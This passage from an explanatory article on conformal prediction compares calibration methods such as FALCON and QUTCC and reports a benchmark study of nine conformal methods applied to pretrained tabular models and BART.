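The FALCON researchers could calculate new outcomes wherever they needed them, which a delivery company could not do. FALCON also corrects only along the variables that the designer chooses. Windows along both energy and angle did worse than windows along energy alone, and coverage dropped beyond the last window.

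QUTCC adjusts the quantile levels instead of the interval ends. Its network takes the level as an input, so calibration can move the levels from 0.05 and 0.95 to, for example, 0.03 and 0.97. This widens the intervals more where outcomes vary more. Ye and colleagues compared QUTCC with a method that multiplies all widths by one factor, with both calibrated to 90% coverage. In images whose noise grows with brightness, QUTCC's intervals for the brightest pixels were 38% shorter. In magnetic resonance image reconstruction, where one factor was already nearly sufficient, the reduction was only 0.5% to 2.8%. The coverage guarantee still applies only to the average over pixels.

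The broadest test so far gives little reason to expect a general solution. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues applied nine conformal methods, five of which let the correction vary with the input, to seven pretrained tabular models and to BART, an older method that adds up many small decision trees. Before calibration, BART's intervals covered too many outcomes on average. Calibrating them with the four steps above brought the average close to 90% but lowered coverage in the worst-covered slice of the inputs. Calibration could do little to improve the pretrained models' average coverage, which was already close to the target.

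None of the nine methods consistently improved coverage in the worst-covered slice across models and target levels. At high targets, some of the adaptive methods returned infinite intervals for part of the data, which raises coverage but gives the user no information.
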